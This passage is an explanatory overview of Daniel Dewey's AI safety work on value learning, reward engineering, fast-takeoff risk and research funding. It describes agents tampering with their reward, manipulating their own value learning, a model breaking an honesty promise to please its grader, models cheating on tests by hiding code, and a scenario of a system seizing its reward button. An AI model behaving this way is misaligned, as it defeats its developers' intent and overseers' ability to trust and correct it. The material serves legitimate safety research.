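# Daniel Dewey on value learning, reward engineering and funding AI safety research

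## 2011: the proposal for agents that learn what to value

Daniel Dewey is a researcher and former grantmaker in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep very capable AI systems from doing serious harm. In 2011 he published a six-page conference paper on what goals such systems should have. It proposed an agent that starts out unsure what it should pursue and treats everything it sees as evidence on that question. Dewey later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and then ran the grantmaking on risks from advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

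The proposal is a reply to reinforcement learning, a standard way of building agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, the reward, after each action, and its designer trains or defines it to make the total as large as possible. A utility function does a similar job by assigning a number to every possible course of events according to how good it is. Dewey's argument depends on the fact that reward reaches the agent as a signal from outside, whereas the agent itself applies a utility function to the futures it predicts.

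Dewey's motive comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and could therefore set off an "intelligence explosion" of repeated self-improvement. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) reasons that if this happened, how well human values fared afterwards would depend on the goals of the resulting agents. He spends little time on whether Good was right and focuses on what an extremely intelligent reinforcement learner would do.

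### Agents that the world can alter

Textbooks usually describe an agent as a mathematical function that the environment cannot change. In cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $y_k$ and receives an observation $x_k$. The function maps the record of these actions and observations, called the interaction history, to the agent's next action.

Dewey replaces this picture with what he calls an agent implementation, a physical structure that computes the function for as long as nothing interferes with it. A robot can crush its own processor, or open its case and change the program. The distinction hardly matters for a weak agent, but it matters a good deal for one far more capable than people, because its actions can change its hardware, its memory and the wire that carries its reward, as they can other parts of the world.

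### Reward as the final goal

To reason about agents much more intelligent than any in existence, Dewey needs a standard of ideal performance. He takes it from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised reinforcement learner, which considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, but it fixes what better and better reinforcement learners approximate. Dewey's simplified version is

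$$y_k=\arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{x_k\,yx_{k+1:m}}(r_k+\dots+r_m)\;P(yx_{\le m}\mid yx_{<k}\,y_k)\qquad(1)$$

Here $k$ is the present cycle and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life. The term $yx_{<k}$ is the history so far, $yx_{k+1:m}$ is the part after the present cycle, and $yx_{\le m}$ is a complete history. Each $r$ is the reward in one observation, so the bracketed terms add up to all the reward still to come. $P$ is the probability of a complete history, given the past and the action under consideration. The sum runs over every way the remaining cycles could go, and "arg max" picks the action that makes the sum largest.

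The formula has no term for the task. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for winning at chess. Winning is then a means to reward, and the agent will drop it when it finds a better one, such as seizing the device that issues the rewards and guarding it against anyone who might switch it off. Researchers now call this reward tampering, which means getting reward by interfering with the process that produces it instead of doing the intended task.

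This is why, on Dewey's account, reinforcement learning becomes harder to use as agents become more intelligent. A weak agent knows only the way to get reward that its designer intended, so it gets reward only by doing the task. A stronger agent finds other ways, and the designer has to keep each of them less attractive than the task.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of the same behaviour. The designer wants an agent on a grid to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The grid also contains the numbers that set the reward for each type of object, and the agent can switch each number between minus one and plus one by stepping on it. An optimal reinforcement learner sets both numbers to plus one and collects both rocks and diamonds.

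### A fixed utility function

Dewey's first repair is to take the reward out:

$$y_k=\arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{x_k\,yx_{k+1:m}}U(yx_{\le m})\;P(yx_{\le m}\mid yx_{<k}\,y_k)\qquad(2)$$

$U$ is a fixed utility function that scores a complete interaction history. Everything else is unchanged. Dewey calls this kind of agent an observation-utility maximizer.

Dewey argues that such an agent would not rewrite $U$ to give everything top marks, because formula (2) scores futures with the agent's current $U$. A future in which the agent has altered its utility function and sits idle scores poorly under the current $U$, so the formula does not select the action that leads there. The same reasoning rules out false memories. Sensor tampering is a harder case, since the agent might put a flattering picture in front of its own camera. Dewey replies that doing so leaves traces in the history, and that a well-designed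 $U$ will discount whatever the camera records afterwards.

In the real world, this agent differs from a reward maximizer. Formula (1) does turn into formula (2) if every reward except the last is zero and the last is defined as $U$ of the whole history. But nobody can fix a real agent's reward by definition, because the reward is part of an observation, which the environment delivers and the agent can therefore interfere with.

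The reply about sensors requires much more of the designer. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function over histories exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. This function gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. They concede that the function would be of little use, since anyone able to write it could usually program the behaviour directly.

Stability also has a drawback. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that judges the future by its current reward function may have reason to protect that function from its own users. They credit this way of judging the future to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work as well as to Dewey. In their grid example, the initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks, and a user standing on one square would correct it. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour steers around the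 user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though its current function will govern all its future actions walks past the user, accepts the correction and ends up collecting diamonds.

### The value learner

With a fixed $U$, then, the designer has to write down everything that matters before the agent starts. Dewey's second repair lets the agent be uncertain about $U$ instead:

$$y_k=\arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{x_k\,yx_{k+1:m}}P_1(yx_{\le m}\mid yx_{<k}\,y_k)\sum_{U}U(yx_{\le m})\;P_2(U\mid yx_{\le m})\qquad(3)$$

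$P_1$ is the old $P$, the agent's forecast of events. The inner sum runs over a pool of candidate utility functions. $P_2$ gives the probability that a particular $U$ is the right one given a complete history, so it determines how the history counts as evidence about $U$. The agent scores each possible history by every candidate, weights the scores by $P_2$, and picks the action with the highest average score. Dewey calls this agent a value learner.

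The weights in the inner sum are those the agent would hold at the end of the history, which gives it a reason to gather information. The LessWrong essay *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich and does not know whether the customer is at home or at work. The drone's present values are evenly split between the two destinations, so by those values, accepting a small loss to locate the customer looks wasteful. The loss is well worth accepting by the values the drone will have once it knows where the customer is.

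*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, contrasts value learning with reinforcement learning using the example of an owner who calls some of an agent's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner would try to hear the word as often as possible, while a value learner would treat it as a clue to something hidden. Tricking the owner into repeating the word would only make the clue less reliable.

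The main dispute is whether formula (3) really has that property. Dewey says in a footnote that an agent whose beliefs obey the axioms of probability cannot purposefully raise or lower the probability of any utility function. Similarly, someone who gives rain a 70 per cent chance may become more or less confident after reading the forecast, but cannot expect to become more confident on average.

### Tea, coffee and a coerced answer

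In this illustration, which does not come from Dewey's paper, a machine serves drinks to a user who wants tea with probability 0.7 and coffee with probability 0.3. Serving tea is worth 10 if the user wants tea, serving coffee is worth 6 if the user wants coffee, and serving the wrong drink is worth 0. The machine can serve tea at once, ask first and get an honest answer, or press the user until the user says "tea". Asking or pressing subtracts 1 from the value.

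| Action | Worth if the user wants tea | Worth if the user wants coffee | Score if any statement counts as proof | Score if coerced statements count for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve tea at once | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Ask, then serve | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Press for "tea", then serve tea | 9 | −1 | 9 | 6 |

If the evidence rule treats any statement as proof, pressing scores highest. The probability that the user wants tea rises to 1, and the score is 10 minus the penalty of 1, or 9. If the rule discounts coerced statements, the probability stays at 0.7, pressing scores 7 minus 1, or 6, and the machine asks instead.

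It is tempting to say that the credulous machine breaks the axioms, which would save the footnote. It need not break them. Write $a$ for an action and $h$ for a history that might follow it. The axioms guarantee that

$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\,P(U\mid h,a)=P(U\mid a)$$

so the average of the agent's later beliefs equals the probability of $U$ given that it takes action $a$. They do not guarantee that this number is the same for every action. For the credulous machine the probability of "tea is right" is 0.7 given asking and 1 given pressing, and both figures can sit in one consistent set of beliefs. The footnote needs a further premise, that the agent's choice of action carries no information about which utility function is correct. The sceptical machine satisfies it. Whether a given value learner does depends on how someone wrote $P_2$.

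### Cake or death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, reaches the missing premise through a different argument. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and he thanks Dewey for comments. He describes an agent that considers it equally likely that baking cakes is right and that killing people is right. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer which is right before it acts.

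If, first, the agent judges its future actions by its present values, asking scores 1 and not asking scores 1.5, so it does not ask, which is the drone's error. Armstrong notes that Dewey's paper mixes this faulty approach with the sound one, because it does not distinguish between worlds that look the same to the agent. The criticism is fair, but it does not apply to this example. Formula (3) weights utility functions by the complete future history, which includes the answer the agent observes, so it avoids the error here. The problem remains when two worlds produce the same history but differ in what is right. In *value loading*, an article for the institute's wiki, Dewey gives a version in which the weights depend on the world itself, and Armstrong works from a formula of that form.

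An agent that judges actions by its future values can still have a motive to manipulate what it learns. Suppose it predicts that the programmer will answer "cake". Asking now scores 1, for one cake valued in full. Not asking leaves the agent's values evenly split and scores 1.5, for three deaths valued at half, so the agent chooses to stay ignorant. If cakes had been easier to make than deaths, it would have schemed to get the answer. Armstrong's remedy is a condition that the drinks machine lacked, conservation of expected ethics, which requires that no action change the expected probability that a utility function is correct.

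He then shows that even this is too weak. Suppose the agent will soon learn which of cake and death it can make three of and which it can make only one of, but doesn't know yet. If it learns nothing about which option is right, it will make three of the easy one, for an expected score of 1.5. Now a reliable source is about to reveal that the right option is the hard one. If the agent heard this, it would make one of the hard option and score 1, so it avoids the source. Yet cake and death are symmetrical here, and the expected probability that each is right stays at one half whatever the agent does. The claim in Dewey's footnote is true of this agent, but the agent still manipulates its own learning.

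Armstrong's stronger condition requires the expected probability to stay the same given any fact. He admits he does not know how to build an agent that meets this condition, and suspects the condition may be too strict to be useful. He turns instead to an agent that receives a compensating bonus or penalty whenever its values change, so that it neither seeks nor resists the change. Oddly, this agent will sacrifice anything it may come to value later for a tiny amount of what it values now.

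### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give these problems general definitions. A learning process, in their terms, assigns probabilities to reward functions once a history is complete, which is the job $P_2$ does for Dewey. The process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. If the agent's own actions can push the expectation in some direction, the process is riggable. A stronger property is to be uninfluenceable, which requires the probabilities to come from facts about the environment:

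$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

$R$ is a reward function, $h$ is a complete history, and $\mu$ is a possible environment. The agent learns which environment it is in, and that environment determines what the agent should pursue.

Their running example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, whichever a parent names, and would earn more as a banker. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the learning is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, and the learning is riggable. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, neither parent is more likely to say "banker" and the learning is unriggable, but the choice of parent can still decide the outcome.

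A learning process can be unriggable and still unsafe. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess agent that will play white and aim for a white win if a coin lands heads, and play black and aim for a black win if it lands tails. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals but not the sides, so that it will aim for its opponent to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half after the swap, but the agent makes it because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

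Riggable learning fails in a starker way. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the best policy to give up reward with certainty, according to every reward function it might learn. The drinks machine gives up reward in this way without any relabelling. In the table, pressing is worth one point less than serving tea at once, whether the user wants tea or coffee, but the credulous machine presses anyway.

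They also trained simple agents on a small grid and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Reaching the money gave a reward of 10 if the correct career was banker, reaching the stethoscope gave 1 if it was doctor, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the riggable agent learned to ask neither and head for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct one. The comparison agent fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9. It used a counterfactual rule, under which the right reward function is the one the learning process would have produced had the agent followed a fixed default policy. An order to maximise whatever someone would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on works the same way. The agent can forge the letter, but it learns nothing from the forgery about what the person would have written.

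These remedies require the designer to decide a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An agent with no reason to bias what it learns may still have reason to learn it faster, for instance by forcefully interrogating the user, as Everitt and colleagues point out.

### The pool and the evidence rule

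Dewey did not specify which utility functions go into the pool or what counts as evidence for them, and the proposal depends on both choices. *Value learners & wireheading* observes that the inner sum of formula (3) is itself a function of the interaction history. If that function is called $U^*$, formula (3) is formula (2) with $U^*$ in place of $U$. The value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximizer whose utility function someone has specified indirectly. If $U^*$ gives a high score to histories containing a coerced "tea", nothing else in the design will stop the agent from pursuing them. The essay also warns that an agent that approximates the formula by looking only a fixed number of steps ahead may have reason to sabotage its later selves, whose horizon will lie further in the future.

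The agent also cannot learn the evidence rule while it operates. Everitt and colleagues explain that the intended reward function never appears in the data, so the designer has to supply the link between what users do and what they want. If the designer gets this link wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015) shows that the pool and the rule are hard to get right when the evidence is a set of labelled examples. A system trained on happy people marked good and suffering people marked bad may learn to value human-shaped puppets that proclaim happiness, if the training set has no such puppets marked worthless. A system taught to make diamond, defined by bonds between carbon atoms, may lose its goal when it adopts a model of physics that has protons and neutrons but no longer lists atoms. Soares also warns that a system that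 serves its operator's preferences may do best by manipulating the operator into preferences that are easier to satisfy. Forbidding it to influence the operator does not solve this, because every question it asks influences the operator.

### What later work took up

Dewey's framing had more influence than his formula. *Superintelligence 21* calls his paper the main work on value learning in AI safety, and Bostrom's book devotes a section to the idea and offers candidate answers to the question Dewey had left open. One, from Paul Christiano, defines the goal as whatever a mathematically specified virtual human would report after reflecting with enormous computing power. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites Dewey on the danger that an agent will hijack its reward and on utility functions as the alternative. Everitt and colleagues adopted his agents as design principles and worked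 out the assumptions under which each one removes the incentive to tamper.

Value learning became one of the standing problems at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute in 2011. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents Soares's paper as the last of six that set out the institute's research agenda. It is hard to say how much of this is owed to Dewey, since Soares's reference list does not include him.

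Most methods that actually learn goals from people originated separately from Dewey's proposal. In 2000, eleven years before his paper, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, from 2016, extends that work to a machine that helps a person whose reward function it does not know, which makes it perhaps the method most similar to formula (3). Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method, which fits a reward model to people's choices between samples of behaviour, also comes from machine learning practice. *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that much work on inverse reinforcement learning tries to imitate people and can at best match them, while ambitious value learning seeks a utility function good enough for a system to pursue far beyond human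 ability. Dewey's paper shares the latter aim but offers no algorithm for achieving it.

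## 2013 to 2015: reward engineering, fast takeoff and a research agenda

By 2013 Dewey was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ross Andersen interviewed him for *Omens*, an essay in the magazine Aeon about human extinction. Dewey told Andersen that most goals, pursued with enough power, leave no room for people. A superintelligence, he said, might take the Earth apart to build solar panels, with as much concern for humans as builders have for an ant colony on their plot. He also described a question-answering machine whose makers reward it by pressing a button. When they ask for a cure for a disease, it supplies a genetic sequence that actually produces a tiny factory under its control, then uses the factory to guard the button and press it as fast as possible.

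The button story puts his 2011 case against reinforcement learning in popular form. A year later he took a more practical line.

### The reward engineering principle

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (2014), Dewey argued that as reinforcement learners become more general and autonomous, designing their rewards becomes more important and more difficult. A general agent works in many kinds of settings, and an autonomous one acts for longer without a person checking it. Early AI researchers could set reward design aside and focus on making systems good at reaching whatever goal someone set. Dewey expected that to change in both applied and theoretical work.

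Dewey had already made the claim about difficulty in 2011, when he treated the flaw in reinforcement learning as a reason to build a different kind of agent. He now assumed that researchers would keep using reinforcement learning, and made reward design a subject of study in its own right.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook has an example of the problem. A vacuum-cleaning robot earns reward for the dirt it collects. If it can empty its bag onto the floor, it earns most by dumping the same dirt and collecting it again. A robot that cannot empty its bag cleans the room properly under the same reward, so the designer may not notice the mistake until the robot gains that ability.

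A rough calculation, which is not Dewey's, illustrates how fast such mistakes add up. Suppose each unintended strategy an agent can find has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting more reward than the intended behaviour. If the agent can find 100 such strategies, the chance that none does is about 90 per cent. With 1,000 strategies it is 37 per cent, and with 5,000 it is below 1 per cent. To get back to 90 per cent with 5,000 strategies, the designer would have to cut the chance for each one to about one in 47,000.

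A bad reward is also more dangerous when an agent acts alone, without a person to approve each step and refuse the bad ones.

Under the principle, designers will have to keep improving, but they will not necessarily fail. They might learn to build better rewards, or use capable AI systems to do the scoring, and so cut the error rate as fast as the agent's options multiply.

### Christiano's version of the problem

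Paul Christiano took the name "reward engineering" from Dewey and defined the problem more precisely. An agent, A, learns to maximise its reward. The designer wants to set the reward so that, if A earns a lot of it, people will be happy with how A behaves. Christiano assumes that the designer can consult an overseer, H, which already makes good decisions and is smarter than A. The designer may consult H as many times as necessary to score a record of what A did. The problem is to turn H's judgments into a reward under which A's best strategy is to make good decisions too.

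Christiano considers three methods:

- In direct supervision, H rates A's behaviour or compares two attempts, and A trains to get better ratings.
- In imitation learning, H produces examples, and A earns reward when another model cannot tell A's work from H's.
- In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer infers from H's behaviour what H is trying to achieve, and rewards A for achieving it.

Each method has a weakness. A rater can miss what A knows. If A's task is to write an original story, for example, A can copy an obscure one more easily than H can detect the copying. An imitator may be unable to do a job the way H does, even when it could do the job well in its own way. Inverse reinforcement learning requires a model of H's errors, or it will treat them as what H wanted. Thorough evaluation may also take too many resources to perform on every action, so Christiano expected to combine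 it with methods that learn from a few scored examples and with special training to prevent rare disasters.

Much here depends on the assumption that H is smarter than A, and Dewey's principle suggests this will be hard to maintain. Christiano planned to build the overseer partly out of earlier AI systems, so that it would improve along with the agent. He also used Dewey's term more loosely for research in which one learned model supplies the objective for another, as when an image generator is trained against a network that is itself trained to detect the generator's fakes. A later Alignment Forum essay, *we need a field of reward function design*, calls for research on much the same subject.

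### Do trained models aim at the grader?

Dewey's 2011 argument was about an agent that has reward as its goal by definition. A language model trained by reinforcement learning may not have this goal, because training strengthens the behaviour that came before a reward, and a model can score well without representing reward. Experiments are needed to find out whether such models come to aim at reward.

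Dewey presented his paper at AAAI's 2014 symposium *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*. Another paper there, Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, objected in principle to stories in which an AI that has to make people happy puts them all on a drug. He argued that a machine clever enough to do this would know that its makers never meant it, and that one that ignored such plain evidence would be too irrational to become dangerous. The usual reply is that a machine can understand what its makers meant and still have no motive to do it. In 2014 nobody had a system on which to test either view.

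In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the AI safety lab Apollo Research describe a test for reward-seeking. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. A reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, so the researchers gave models false beliefs under which the two would behave differently.

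They did this by training the models further on invented memos, articles and transcripts, because a model might have taken a statement in the prompt for a test and behaved accordingly. For example, one copy of a model learned that the grader likes one way of writing Python lists and that users like another. A second copy learned the reverse. If the documents had covered only the grader, a helpful model might have inferred that users shared the grader's taste. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. It read that an invented EU law required a coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

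The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$g=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is how often a coding habit appears when the grader supposedly likes it and a rival authority prefers the opposite, and $p_2$ is how often it appears when their preferences are swapped. Taking the logarithm of the odds stops the measure from flattening out near 0 or 100 per cent. A positive $g$ means that the model follows the grader's preference over the rival's. As a check, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right authority each time on short Python tasks.

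They then applied the method to OpenAI's o3 at several stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its preferences in conflicts between two other authorities changed little.

In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke it 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version's rate was already close to 87 per cent before it read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to break promises, but it did so far less often when it believed that the grader rewards honesty.

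In its written reasoning, the late version often described the conflict before following the grader. This is evidence against Loosemore's view, at least for models of this kind, because the model had identified what its developers wanted and acted otherwise.

The results show more directly why reward design matters than why it is difficult. If a model follows the grader even against its developers' wishes, any mistake in the grader becomes a mistake in the model's behaviour. Developers usually correct a wrongly learned goal by adding training cases in which the right and wrong goals lead to different actions. Højmark and colleagues argue that this is difficult with a reward-seeker, because one that predicts the grader correctly will get full marks on the new cases too.

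The study is a limited test of Dewey's principle because it compares more training with less, while Dewey's claim concerns more general and autonomous agents. It also covers only coding tasks, and a model may seek reward in one setting but not another. Learning to cheat on tests had a separate effect, raising the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

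In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or the wrong kind, for the tendency to develop, or o3's training run may have been unusual. One failed replication on a different model is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

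Other evidence shows that models find flaws in rewards without prompting. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with built-in loopholes, including one that allows reward tampering and one in which the model evaluates itself. Models often learned to use the loopholes. Højmark and colleagues cite a test of a released model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, by the evaluation group METR. The model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the task's secret tests, and its cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for a public model in that test setup.

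### Why training might select for reward-seeking

If o3 did come to favour its grader, something in its training must have made that trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same problem with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology:

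$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathrm{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

In training, $z$ is how strongly a response shows some trait, and $w$ is the factor by which an update changes that response's probability. A bar marks an average. The first term is selection, which makes the trait more common if the responses that show it also gain probability. The second term covers changes in how strongly the responses show the trait. Selection depends only on the correlation between $z$ and $w$, so a trait can spread even if it does nothing to earn the reward.

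The experiment trained a language model on school mathematics problems and tracked features of its internal activity. In one version, the researchers kept each response's trait score fixed so that selection was the only effect operating. Over 20 training steps, the direction of a feature's change was linked to whether it had initially correlated with reward, but the size of the change varied.

The prediction from van der Weij and colleagues most relevant to Dewey's principle is that, with the same amount of computing, training on more kinds of task should favour strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is varied enough.

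To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose training has 1,000 steps, and each step multiplies the weight of the strategy the model used by 1.01. Reward-seeking starts with one ten-thousandth of the weight of an ordinary habit that works on a single kind of task. If there is only one kind of task, both strategies grow equally and the habit keeps its 10,000-fold lead. With 100 kinds of task, each habit is used in only 10 steps and grows by about a tenth. Reward-seeking works on every kind of task, so it is used in all 1,000 steps, grows about 21,000-fold and ends up with nearly twice the weight of any one habit.

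Developers also use varied training to make models general. If the prediction holds, the same training will make a model more likely to aim at its grader. That would give Dewey's principle a mechanism that his 2014 thesis did not depend on. The prediction covers which traits spread, but not how hard it is to build a grader worth following.

### Fast takeoff and repeated risk

While working on rewards, Dewey also asked how the world could get through the period in which such mistakes might be fatal. Dewey (2014) describes one route to disaster in *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, a set of slides from May of that year. Someone accidentally misuses a system with very powerful planning abilities. The system adopts aims that help with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources and preserving itself. To pursue them, it builds infrastructure and removes threats on a global scale.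 He adds that such an accident becomes likely over many uses.

Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, starts from the same thought. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI that is too quick for outsiders to respond to. If every AI project carries some risk of a fatal one, the chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk. When each of $n$ projects has an independent risk $p$, the chance of surviving them all is

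$$S_n=(1-p)^n$$

If 20 projects each carry a 5 per cent risk, the chance of surviving them all is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent. Halving the risk of each project only delays this drop, because the chance of survival still falls to about 36 per cent after 40 projects. Dewey therefore looks for ways to end the period of risk as well as to make individual projects safer.

The result depends on several assumptions besides the possibility of a fast takeoff. One is that the risk per project does not shrink too quickly. If the first project carries a 5 per cent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of survival never falls below about 90 per cent, however many projects follow. Another is that the projects' risks are independent. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the standard safety method fails for everyone, and otherwise it works for everyone, each project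 still carries a 5 per cent risk, but the chance of surviving all of them stays at 95 per cent.

The formula also leaves out the possibility that a successful project makes the world safe. If each project has a chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe and a chance $q$ of ending the period of risk, and projects continue until one or the other happens, the chance of survival is $q/(p+q)$. If $p$ and $q$ are both 5 per cent, the chance of survival is 50 per cent. Raising $q$ to 45 per cent increases that chance to 90 per cent, even though no project is any safer.

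Dewey identifies four kinds of strategy that might end the period:

- **International coordination:** states agree to restrict dangerous projects or to run them jointly.
- **Sovereign AI:** an autonomous system acts on its own to prevent a catastrophic takeoff elsewhere.
- **AI-empowered project:** a group of people keeps control of a powerful AI and uses what it can do to stop the danger.
- **Another decisive technological advantage:** a group gains the same power from some other technology, such as advanced nanotechnology.

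He also argues that a workable strategy must hold up if governments take over, regulate or restrict projects. It must also allow for the many projects that will be unable or unwilling to do the extra work, beyond building a powerful AI, that controlling it requires.

These conditions create different problems for the four strategies. Coordination has to include nearly everyone, since each project outside the agreement keeps adding risk. A sovereign AI needs the right goals from the start, and giving an AI the right goals is the unsolved problem in Dewey's 2011 paper. The last two strategies leave decisions with people, but they give a small group power over everyone else, and a government would have strong reasons to seize that power.

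### Two research agendas

In the 2014 slides, Dewey had judged that planning a complete solution in advance was probably too hard, because too little was known about future AI. He suggested helping the people who would eventually face the problem to understand the risks better, coordinate better, and know more about technical safety. He thought ordinary science could address most of this. His example was climate science, where simple models had lasting value, part-time academic work had mattered early on, and the process could take decades or centuries.

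His short 2015 overview, *Three Areas of Research on the Superintelligence Control Problem*, divides the work along similar lines. Technical foresight means working out what kinds of system could become dangerous and how they might develop. Strategy concerns what people and institutions could do about them. System design concerns how to build highly capable systems that remain under control. In the slides, Dewey asks, for example, which resources limit powerful planning, whether the drive to acquire resources can be prevented, how reliably anyone could predict or contain an intelligence explosion, and whether designers could encode humane values or a means of learning them.

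*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2015, is broader and had a wider audience. Dewey wrote it with Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, and it accompanied an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded. The three urge researchers to work on making AI beneficial as well as more capable. The paper's near-term topics include the effects of AI on jobs and inequality, legal liability for self-driving cars, and autonomous weapons.

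The technical part has four headings. Verification is about whether a system meets its specification, and validity is about whether a system that does so could still behave badly. Security covers deliberate attacks, and control covers whether people can correct a system once it is running. The vacuum cleaner dumping its dirt is an example of a validity failure, so reward engineering belongs under that heading. The paper applies the same four headings to long-term research, including work on systems that might one day exceed human abilities in every area.

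The three authors drafted the document together, with major input from Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah, and it does not record who wrote which part.

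## 2015 to 2022: funding AI safety research, and independent work afterwards

The Future of Life Institute followed its 2015 open letter with a call for research proposals on making AI robust and beneficial, and Dewey helped run the call. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), 37 projects received funding through the call, including $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy.

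That contribution led to Dewey's next job. Holden Karnofsky (2016), who then led Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that the organisation came to think potential risks from advanced AI might justify a full-time hire and took Dewey on for a trial. By April 2016 Dewey was its program officer for the subject and worked on nothing else. Karnofsky and his colleague Nick Beckstead also planned to spend a good deal of their own time on it.

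Dewey left Open Philanthropy in about the spring of 2021. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) lists him as the investigator of an April 2021 award, but Open Philanthropy called him its former program officer when it described a May 2021 grant to him.

### The case for working on AI

In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) told an audience of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, why Open Philanthropy gave AI so much attention. He started with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at more than 10 per cent. He said that few other funders had entered the field and that AI researchers had been easier to interest in it than he expected.

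Open Philanthropy also believed its money would matter most if human-level AI came soon, so Dewey asked whether each project would help if that happened within about 20 years. On this reasoning, a funder can sensibly plan for an early date even if it thinks a later one is more likely.

He divided the dangers into strategic risks and misalignment risks. Strategic risks come from how governments and companies react to the prospect of transformative AI. Their reactions might include an arms race or a pre-emptive war, and the winner might use its advantage to benefit a few. Racing also makes accidents more likely, because developers in a hurry spend less on safety.

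Misalignment risks arise when people act on the world mostly through AI systems but cannot get those systems to pursue the intended objectives reliably. Dewey showed a picture of a panda altered to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. He chose it as a simple case of a trained system departing from human judgement, and said it did not capture the whole problem.

He had two research priorities for misalignment. The first, reward learning, continues his 2011 paper. He said it would be bad if people could build only systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as a bank balance or the reward arriving through some channel, because most of what people care about is hard to measure. He wanted systems that improve their understanding of a task by working with people, and that act conservatively when they are unsure and the stakes are high, a caution that was not built into his 2011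 value learner.

The second priority was reliability. Developers train a system on a small fraction of the situations it will later face, and they need to know that it won't behave very differently in the others.

Dewey singled out a recent joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind as promising, Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method for learning from human feedback. His judgment was good, as developers later made human feedback a standard part of training language models.

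### Why fund a field

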